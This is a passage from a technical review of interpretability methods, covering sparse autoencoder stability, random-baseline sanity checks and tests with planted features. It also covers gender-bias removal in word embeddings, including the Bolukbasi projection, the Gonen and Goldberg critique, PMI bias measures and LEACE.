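If the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to 1/i², the number of features the theorem guarantees grows like √m, where m is the number of directions in the dictionary. Increasing m 32-fold, from 4,096 to 131,072, increases the number of guaranteed features only 5.7-fold. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. For real embeddings, the theory predicts that some directions will persist, but not how many.

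Broad and narrow features that always occur together need a separate theorem, because their directions are not unique. If feature j never occurs without feature i, then for any λ ≥ 0

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

Both sides use two non-negative weights and are active on the same inputs, but they use different directions for j. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough SAE identifies when both features are active, but it may not recover their original directions.

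### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts from gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions, and k increased from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

*What Learned Embeddings Encode* first tests whether directions persist as the dictionary grows. Of the 4,096 directions in one Gemini SAE, 72.6% had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. For Nemotron, the figure was 69.4%. When features were matched by when they were active, with a correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

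The team varied the data by training SAEs with 16,384 directions on five collections of text. One collection contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another excluded all such datasets. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For PCA, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

PCA is a weak baseline for this comparison, because a small change in the data can rotate components with nearly equal variances into each other. The team compared all the components, including the many weak ones for which this is likely. The results show that SAE directions are more stable than principal components when the data changes, but not that SAE directions are the atoms of the theory.

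### Feature splitting

The third test concerned feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small SAE splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Critics have taken this as a sign that the directions merely reflect the chosen dictionary size. Peng and colleagues predict that the broad feature returns once the dictionary is large enough.

Suppose an embedding contains a "pet" direction plus a "dog" or a "cat" direction. An SAE that has only one direction available for this family learns mostly "pet". With two, it learns the mixtures "pet + dog" and "pet + cat", which Peng and colleagues call molecules, and no single direction is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

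They found this pattern for inputs that begin with the letter "a". The table gives the share of inputs that activate the broad "a" direction of three Gemini SAEs.

| Directions | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, directions that mix "a" with a narrower prefix have taken over most of the inputs. But the smaller SAEs also had a lower k, and the dip disappeared when the team raised k to match the largest SAEs. Feature splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active directions, in which case the return of the broad feature is weak evidence for an effect of size. Still, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 directions were best at recovering both broad and narrow features across prefixes, cities and biological species.

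### Size, sparsity and thresholds

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how the percentages are calculated. About 2,970 of the 4,096 Gemini directions persist, but they could match at most 2.3% of the directions in the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries of equal size, in which rare features make up much of the total. A common core could persist in every SAE while most of a large dictionary changed with the seed. The recovery principle gives a reason to expect this, since the number of guaranteed features grows with dictionary size but their share can fall. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger dictionaries.

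The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly loose. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a direction can match two others that are perpendicular to each other. Because Peng and colleagues matched the small dictionary with each larger one separately, a persistent direction's matches in two larger dictionaries need not resemble each other. The threshold can also be too strict for narrow features. If aᵢ and aⱼ are perpendicular, the alternative direction aⱼ − 1.1aᵢ has a cosine of only 0.67 with aⱼ, so it would not count as a match even though it is active on exactly the same texts.

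The pairing rule seems to matter less. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share when they paired each direction with its nearest neighbour instead of using Hungarian pairing, and Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same matches with either rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, from the average best cosine to the strict test on encoder and decoder.

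Sparsity could explain the collapse at k = 256 in Pythia-70m. At that k, the uniqueness theorem would require any 512 of the 8,192 directions to be clearly independent in a space of 512 dimensions, which is the most that space allows. For Gemini at k = 128, only any 256 directions must be clearly independent, in 3,072 dimensions. The kind of vector may also matter. Peng and colleagues tested finished text embeddings and left the residual stream to future work, whereas the seed studies used the internal states of language models.

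According to the recovery principle, a feature's frequency determines whether an SAE finds it, but in the experiments of Lim and colleagues, frequency predicted stability only slightly better than chance, and no better than chance for GPT-2. The advice on sparsity also conflicts. Peng and colleagues recommend larger dictionaries with enough active directions to separate the molecules, while all three seed studies of TopK SAEs found that raising k reduced agreement. If the right K exists, agreement should peak near it, but none of these studies found such a peak.

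Recurrence also doesn't prove that a direction is atomic. Two SAEs with the same size, data and k could both learn the same mixture, such as "pet + dog". Comparing SAEs of different sizes is a better test, and comparing across models is better still. Peng and colleagues matched features in the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by when they were active. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. The matches include features as specific as mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities, but at the stricter threshold more than 90% of each dictionary has no counterpart in the other.

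Peng and colleagues tested three predictions, but none concerns a change of seed alone. A direct test would be to train several SAEs of each size on the same embeddings and count the directions that recur in all of them. Under the theory, this count should keep growing with SAE size, even if the percentage of directions that recur falls. For now, an auditor can pool several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the directions that recurred most often and, after brief further training, obtained almost the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE.

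## Controlled tests: known factors and random baselines

A direction that recurs in every training run could still come from the method, since every run uses the same method. To check, researchers can plant known factors in artificial data and see whether the method finds them. They can also replace part of the SAE, or part of the model, with random numbers and see how far the scores fall.

Reconstruction scores need such a check because a large dictionary can approximate almost any vector. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. If each step removed the same share of what remained, 20 steps would remove about 90% of the original squared length, even though the directions have nothing to do with how the vector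 arose.

Readable labels also need a check, because a direction that responds to a single word, such as "papers", is easy to label accurately, and even an untrained network can tell that word from others.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features:

x = Σᵢ bᵢcᵢfᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a random direction of length one, bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the feature's strength. Each vector had 20 active features on average. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million vectors to 6 in 100, a long tail like the one researchers find in real SAEs. The team gave every SAE 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active ones to match the data, which isn't possible for a real model because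 the true numbers are unknown.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a direction with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9% of the features in the same data, so the vectors contained enough information to identify them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active directions, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

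With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. These recovery percentages weight all features equally, whether they occur in 6% of vectors or in three out of a million. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The SAEs therefore found much of what is usually active, but they mostly missed rare features. They may be of little use to an auditor looking for a rare property, such as an uncommon illness among a company's users.

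The team also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark whose planted features are correlated. The table shows the results for 100 active directions. The last column is the average cosine between each true feature and its closest SAE direction.

| SAE | Explained variance | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 94.7% | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 89.1% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 88.9% | 0.50 |
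| Matryoshka | 84.0% | 0.38 |

### Random parts in the SAE

For real models the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. They used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 directions and about 160 active directions per token. There were three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to activate each one.
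- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but the cosine between each direction and its starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a direction are random and never change. The SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions were still close to where they had started, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

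The team scored the SAEs on three tasks besides reconstruction. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each direction, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 texts activate that direction. For sparse probing, the team picked the direction that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other texts, and trained a linear probe on it. For causal editing, they replaced some of the SAE weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the language model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages success at changing the country and success at preserving the language.

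Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single baseline achieved all of these scores. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one, as the figures for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one direction | Probing, five directions | Causal editing |
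|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The gaps are larger than they look, because even a trivial method scores above zero on each of these tasks. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, since it would preserve everything it should. The frozen decoder's 0.55 therefore represents very little editing. In a later layer of Gemma, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not separate good SAEs from bad ones there.

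The team made 30 comparisons per measure, using three seeds, across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. So "match" is too strong a word, but the trained SAE's advantage is small for a method that is supposed to discover a model's features.

Which part is random also matters, because interpretability and probing depend on when a direction is active, which the encoder determines. The good labels in both frozen-decoder baselines show that a good label is weak evidence that the direction itself is right. They don't show that labels arise without learning, because both baselines train the encoder freely. The frozen encoder is the better test of the labels, and the trained SAE clearly beats it, since only about 30% of the frozen encoder's directions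 scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The frozen encoder's probing score is harder to dismiss, because some of its 73,728 random patterns will correlate with almost any concept.

The soft-frozen directions are arguably not very random. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a vector that was originally at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this objection with a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduced explained variance to 0.69 but left probing at 0.64 and editing at 0.68.

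### Random weights in the model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAE alone and randomised the language model. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the same model with random weights that have the mean and variance of the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings
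- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, even when the same word occurs twice

A language model labelled 100 directions from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words really activated that direction. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower. Reconstruction was similar for trained and random versions in many settings. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data, which was tested on some of the models, did not change the overall pattern.

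The label scores also did not reflect the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1b, SAEs with only two directions per dimension and four active directions reconstructed the vectors clearly worse than standard SAEs did, but their interpretability scores were similar.

Heap and colleagues propose two possible causes. One is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves this. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so the input could have the form x = Dz + noise, where only a few entries of z are active. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

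Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The same few entries of z now appear along new directions, and an SAE can look for them there. The other possible cause is that a random network makes its vectors sparser. To test this, the team passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network. An SAE could describe the resulting outputs almost as sparsely as it could describe outputs from inputs with planted features. GloVe word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

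The team leaves open which cause matters more in transformers. Their control removes any fixed link between a word and its vector, and the labels then fail. This suggests that readable labels require an input that represents the same word the same way each time, regardless of any sparsity the network adds.

A measure that does separate the networks is how widely a direction's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

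H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

The entropy is 0 for a direction that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. One direction in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on the word "trainers" regardless of its meaning, in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

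High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept, since the control had high entropy in every layer. High entropy combined with an accurate label is a better sign, and Heap and colleagues found that combination only in the trained model. In random models, the more tokens a direction responded to, the less accurate its label was.

The overlap may be partly specific to language, where a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, does not have to be a rare item in the input.

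### Shoppers with known habits

Kozaczuk and colleagues built known factors into more realistic data. They defined 75 shopping habits, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and gave each of 100,000 artificial users between two and six of them in varying proportions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write a purchase history for each user, including 5–20% unrelated purchases. A text embedding model turned the product names into vectors, and each user's embedding was the average of their product vectors. To make the habits overlap more, the team used random projections to reduce these 768-dimensional averages to between 16 and 128 dimensions.

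The SAE had 300 directions. The team counted a habit as recovered if some direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the habit's average vector. They also compared each user's recovered proportions with the true ones. They adjusted every method except NMF to use about as many parts per user as there were true habits.

- **PCA** recovered at most 9% of the habits in any number of dimensions. Its directions are at right angles, and the habits' vectors are not.
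- **K-means clustering**, which uses the centres of groups of users as directions, recovered about 80% throughout. This equalled the SAE in 16 dimensions, but clustering hardly improved with more room. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, it stayed between 69% and 74%, while the SAE rose from 47% in 16 dimensions to 98% in 128.
- **ICA** recovered fewer habits than the SAE but estimated the users' proportions more accurately from 48 dimensions upwards. The data suit it, because the habits are nearly independent.
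- **NMF** recovered fewer habits than the SAE at every threshold and in every number of dimensions.
- **The soft-frozen decoder** kept up with the trained SAE only in the lowest dimensions.

The team repeated the test with a transformer recommender trained on the same histories, whose 256-dimensional user vectors need not be simple sums of habits. Accuracy here is the cosine between recovered and true proportions. The last row gives the best accuracy any linear method could reach.

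| Method | Habits recovered | Accuracy of proportions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 97% | 0.58 |
| ICA | 59% | 0.53 |
| K-means clustering | 52% | 0.45 |
| PCA | 0% | 0.25 |
| Linear ceiling | – | 0.78 |

ICA had recovered 95% and clustering 79% on averaged product vectors of the same size, so the transformer reduced their recovery much more than the SAE's.

The SAE's advantage is in finding directions, but it often split one habit among several of them, so the median correlation between a direction and its habit was only about 0.35 in 128 dimensions. Merging similar directions raised the median to about 0.70. Even after merging, ICA's components were better at picking out the users who had a given habit (average precision among the top-ranked users was 0.75 for ICA and 0.53 for the SAE). An auditor who wants one number per habit might reasonably prefer ICA when the habits are independent.

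### Why the two sets of results differ

Kozaczuk and colleagues show that learned directions can be much better than nearly random ones. Their test differs from the one on Gemma in several ways:

| | Korznikov and colleagues, planted | Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma | Kozaczuk and colleagues, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 2,304 | 16–128 |
| SAE directions | 3,200 | 73,728 | 300 |
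| Directions per dimension | 32 | 32 | 2.3–19 |
| True features | 3,200 | unknown | 75 |
| Truly active per item | about 20 | unknown | 2–6 |

Kozaczuk and colleagues point to overcompleteness, the number of directions per dimension. The soft-frozen decoder does about as well as the SAE with 19 directions per dimension, but not with 2.3. But the number of dimensions also matters by itself. In 16 dimensions, the nearest of 300 random directions to a given habit typically has a cosine of about 0.65 with it, so a small turn is enough to reach the habit. In 128 dimensions, that cosine is about 0.25.

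With 32 random directions per dimension on Gemma, or 73,728 in all, the nearest one still has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. So the baselines' good scores on Gemma cannot come from directions that were close to the true features by chance. More likely, a good score does not require accurate directions. On the shopping data, where the team could compare directions and proportions with the truth, the random baseline fell behind.

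The two studies are compatible. SAEs can recover real factors when the factors are few and the vectors have enough dimensions, but the usual scores may not show whether they have. The shopping data also suited the method, because averaging product vectors makes each user's vector a sum of a few habits by construction.

### Real users

Kozaczuk and colleagues then used the purchases of 5,027 American consumers and the MovieLens ratings. Nobody knows the true habits in these data, so they tested whether the labels help find people who match a description. Given a description such as "new parent", a language model chose the relevant directions from their labels, and the program ranked users by how strongly they activated those directions.

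The table gives the lift, which is the share of correct users among those retrieved divided by the share of correct users among all users. If 8% of users are musicians and 16% of the retrieved users are, the lift is 2. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformer recommenders. The text baseline compares the description with an embedding of the names of the user's purchase categories or films.

| Method | Product categories | Life events | Films, SASRec | Films, BERT4Rec |
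|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.93 | 5.30 | 2.53 | 2.38 |
| ICA | 1.86 | 4.75 | – | – |
| K-means clustering | 1.85 | 4.29 | 2.16 | 2.41 |
| Text baseline | 1.39 | 2.13 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

On purchases, the SAE's lead in lift was statistically significant. On films, its lift did not differ significantly from clustering's, but it gave a score to 98% of the correct users, compared with 81–85% for clustering. The team also searched for 14 demographic groups, using self-reported information that no part of the system had processed. The text baseline fell nearly to chance, and the SAE did significantly better. Film-rating vectors evidently contain some demographic information that film titles alone do not reveal.

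Part of the SAE's lead comes from the labelling. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the labeller in one run on purchases, the SAE stayed ahead, but its lead over ICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03.

Kozaczuk and colleagues did not run the most relevant control, the soft-frozen decoder, on real data. They omitted it because their SAEs had only four directions per dimension and the baseline had done well only at higher ratios on the artificial shoppers. That extrapolation is sensible, but retrieval by label is similar to the tests on which random directions did well in Gemma. The results show that the labels are useful, but they don't establish whether finding these users required learned directions.

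### Comparisons with simpler methods

A comparison between SAEs and PCA depends heavily on the limits placed on each method. On the purchase data, the SAE left 7.5% of the variance unexplained, while PCA and clustering left 36–39%. But the team had limited PCA to a few components per user, which favors the SAE because it is built for sparsity. With all 128 components, PCA would reconstruct these 128-dimensional vectors exactly. This limit is fair if the aim is to describe each user briefly rather than to preserve information.

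When the auditor already knows which property to look for, the natural comparison is with a supervised method. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and similar methods for such cases. They say supervised methods perform well on the concepts they target but cannot discover new ones, and they see SAEs mainly as a tool for open-ended discovery. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering language models.

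Kozaczuk and colleagues tried a limited form of supervision on the purchase data, choosing the 20 directions whose activations correlated most with known purchases in the target category rather than choosing by label. The lift was about 1.9, nearly the same as with labels, so choosing by label sacrifices little lift once the dictionary exists. A probe on the original vectors would show whether the dictionary itself loses information.

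### What a minimum control should include

Each control makes a different thing random, so the right choice depends on the claim:

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The directions are correct | Planted features, and a frozen decoder on the real vectors |
| The activation patterns are learned | A frozen encoder |
| The features result from the model's training | The same method on a network with random weights of the same scale |
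| The SAE is better than something simpler | PCA, ICA or clustering on the same vectors, and a linear probe where labels exist |

Planted data should resemble the real case in the number of dimensions, the number of active features and the spread of their frequencies. How good SAEs looked depended largely on whether the test used 75 habits or 3,200 features. Recovery should also be reported separately for common and rare features.

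Korznikov and colleagues recommend running the frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the trained SAE, using several seeds where possible, and judging each measure separately. An auditor should also report the score for guessing or doing nothing, because without it, 0.55 on causal editing looks like partial success. Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting how many directions are never active, how many are duplicates, and how many recur with a new seed.

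A claim that two models share features needs a control that breaks only the correspondence between those features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired SAE directions from two language models by when they were active, then measured whether the paired directions were arranged similarly in both models. For groups of related directions, such as those for emotions, they compared the score with two random baselines. They shuffled the pairs within a group to test whether the individual pairings matter, and drew random groups of the same size to test whether any two groups would look equally alike. Neither baseline shows that the shared arrangement comes from training, so they also compared the results with SAEs from a randomised Pythia-70m.

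## Removal and recovery: is the information gone when its direction is removed?

Random baselines and planted factors can show whether a method finds the right directions, but not whether those directions hold everything an embedding encodes about a property. An auditor can test this by removing the directions from every vector and trying to recover the property from what remains. If recovery succeeds, the list of directions was incomplete, but a failed recovery is inconclusive because the property may remain in a form that the auditor's classifier cannot read. In the best-known case, a 2016 method seemed to remove gender from word embeddings, but work in 2019 showed that most of the information was still there.

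### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The vectors completed the analogy in the title. They also placed "nurse" and "receptionist" near the "she" end of the line from "she" to "he", and "philosopher" and "architect" near the "he" end.

The team looked for the directions that separate ten pairs of words, such as she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. They used several pairs because single words are unreliable ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). They subtracted the mean of each pair's vectors from both vectors and applied SVD to the results. One direction, g, explained most of the variance, whereas with ten random vectors the share explained by each successive direction falls gradually.

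Removal then has two steps. The first neutralises every word that is not gendered by definition:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖.

The second equalises pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If ν is the pair's mean without its component along g, the two words become

ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g.

The two words in each pair now differ only along g, so every neutralised word is equally close to both. Before this step, "babysit", for example, was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The team used dictionary definitions to help compile a list of 218 gendered words that should not be neutralised, then used a linear classifier to extend it to 6,449 of the 3 million words.

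Crowd workers judged 19% of 150 automatically generated she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the removal, and 6% after it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogies changed by at most 0.4 points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described indirect bias, in which "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football" because both words are associated with women. They attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction, g. After they removed g, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" and "waitress" among the five occupations nearest the softball end of the softball-football axis. But they had no ground truth for indirect bias and did not measure how much was left overall.

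Their own figures suggest that a lot was left. The inner product of two words splits into

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + (the part without g).

Across 327 occupations, the average size of w · g was 0.08. For two occupations with this value, the first term is only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, so deleting g hardly changes how similar they are.

### Neutralised words still cluster

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested these vectors and those from a second method, GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe changes GloVe's training so that gender information collects in the last coordinate, which the user then drops. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word male or female by its original projection on the difference between "he" and "she". The tests therefore measure how well the removed projection can be recovered from the rest of the vector.

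In one test, k-means divided the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters. In another, a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words predicted the gender label of 4,000 others. The last two rows give the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

| Test | word2vec | After removal | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
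|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

"Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

The clustering and classification tests use the most biased words, such as "petite", "sassy", "rookie" and "burly", so the accuracies would probably be lower for typical words. The classifier may also rely largely on topic, since sport is common among the male words. This would hardly answer Gonen and Goldberg's concern, because a program that screens CVs could still learn to favour men from stereotypical words without ever using "he" or "she". But it matters for interpreting the geometry, because the remaining information could consist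 of many ordinary topics that correlate with the he–she contrast rather than a second copy of that contrast.

Removing more directions of the same kind does not solve the problem. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) applied PCA to the differences between gendered pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, and the first ten explained more than 93%. Removing the first component brought the neutral words' average projection on the gender direction close to zero, which is nearly guaranteed if that component is the gender direction.

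Kresin and colleagues also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of words, such as female and male names, by their average similarity to words for topics such as family and career. As they removed more components, WEAT scores rose and fell irregularly, while the vectors moved further from their original positions and words generally kept fewer of their old neighbours. No single component had a strong effect on the scores.

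### Measuring bias in the counts

To find out how strongly a text associates an occupation with women, one can also skip the embeddings and count. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, use a difference of two PMI values. If A is a list of female words, B a list of male words and C the occupation, then

bias = PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log[P(C | A) / P(C | B)].

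P(C | A) is the probability that a word near one of the female words is C. In the 2014 English Wikipedia, the bias of "nurse" was 1.316, so the word was e^1.316 = 3.73 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one. A difference between two cosines can't be interpreted this directly.

The measure also comes with a margin of error. For words that make up a small share of the contexts, the standard error is approximately

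√(1/f(A, C) + 1/f(B, C)),

where f(A, C) and f(B, C) are the numbers of co-occurrences. Suppose "nurse" occurs 37 times among 100,000 words near female terms and 10 times among 100,000 near male terms. The ratio is 3.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 7.4. With ten times as much text and the same ratio, the interval shrinks to between 3.0 and 4.6.

Valentini and colleagues compared the PMI measure of bias with the share of women in US occupations. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. The PMI bias differed significantly from zero for most occupations. The usual test for embeddings, which shuffles words between the female and male lists, found a significant bias for only two occupations, because it has little statistical power with lists of eight words. However, the PMI test treats every co-occurrence as independent. A single biography of a nurse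 may contain dozens of related co-occurrences, so the true uncertainty is larger than the test estimates.

An auditor can trace every count to the passages it came from and read them. Embedding measures combine direct co-occurrences with indirect associations through other words, which makes them harder to explain but helps when direct co-occurrences are rare. Counts can mislead because people tend to mention what is unusual. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". This effect did not dominate the counts in Wikipedia, probably because the lists also contain pronouns.

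The PMI measure would miss most of what Gonen and Goldberg found. A text could show zero bias for every occupation and still produce vectors that cluster by gender, much as the months stayed on a circle after researchers neutralised all the co-occurrence counts between month names.

### What LEACE guarantees

The gender direction comes from ten pairs of words, so there is no reason to expect deleting it to remove everything a classifier could use. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out what an eraser must remove when every item has a label, such as the gender of the person in a biography.

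"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" aims to prevent any linear predictor b + Wx from doing better than a constant guess under any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression. The paper calls this property linear guardedness and proves that it holds if and only if all classes have the same mean vector.

If all classes have the same mean vector, a linear predictor can do no better under a convex loss than a constant prediction. Convexity makes the average loss over a class at least as high as the loss at the class's average prediction, and for a linear predictor that average is the prediction for the class's mean vector. When the means are equal, making that one prediction for every example does at least as well. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the best constant predictor lowers the logistic loss.

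LEACE makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in squared distance. For two classes, let δ be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ.

LEACE subtracts δ in proportion to the fraction, which is a linear estimate of the class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction when a property has only two values.

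A small example shows how this differs from projecting δ away. Suppose the property z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, n is an unrelated number with mean zero, and the embedding is (z + n, n). The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so an ordinary projection deletes that coordinate and leaves (0, n). LEACE uses the second coordinate to isolate z in the first, then subtracts exactly z and leaves (n, n).

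After LEACE was applied to BERT vectors of short biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender from them better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The difference between women and men in the rate of correctly recognised professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised it again to 0.158. So most of the gap can return even though no linear predictor can detect gender across the whole dataset.

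### Four points with equal means

One reason is that classes with equal means can differ in every other way. For example, suppose the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are equally common, and the property is the product of their coordinates.

| Product | Points | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The means are already equal, so LEACE subtracts nothing and returns the same four points. Yet multiplying the coordinates recovers the property without error. A neural network can do this with two ReLU units, because for these points

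ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1.

The example also suggests how the gap between women and men could return. Let the first coordinate be the profession, 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers, and let the product of the two coordinates be gender. The second coordinate then equals gender among nurses and its opposite among engineers. A linear classifier trained only on nurses would predict their gender without mistakes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes linear guardedness across all items from guardedness within each class of the task.

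The guarantee covers convex losses, but not every way of scoring a classifier. It does not cover accuracy, since a straight line still classifies three of the four points correctly. It also does not cover the AUC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose every man scores 0, while women score −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. Both averages are 0, but a random man outscores a random woman two times out of three, which is an AUC of about 0.67.

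Belrose and colleagues claim only linear erasure. They suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless the researchers know in detail how the data were generated. Other researchers have erased properties using non-linear kernels, but the erasure did not carry over well to different kernels.

An auditor who removes too much could also mistake general damage for an effect of the property. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it used. To remove part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, this method deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE deleted 17. Removal had its largest effect on BERT's predictions in layer 6 with the older method and in layer 11 with LEACE.

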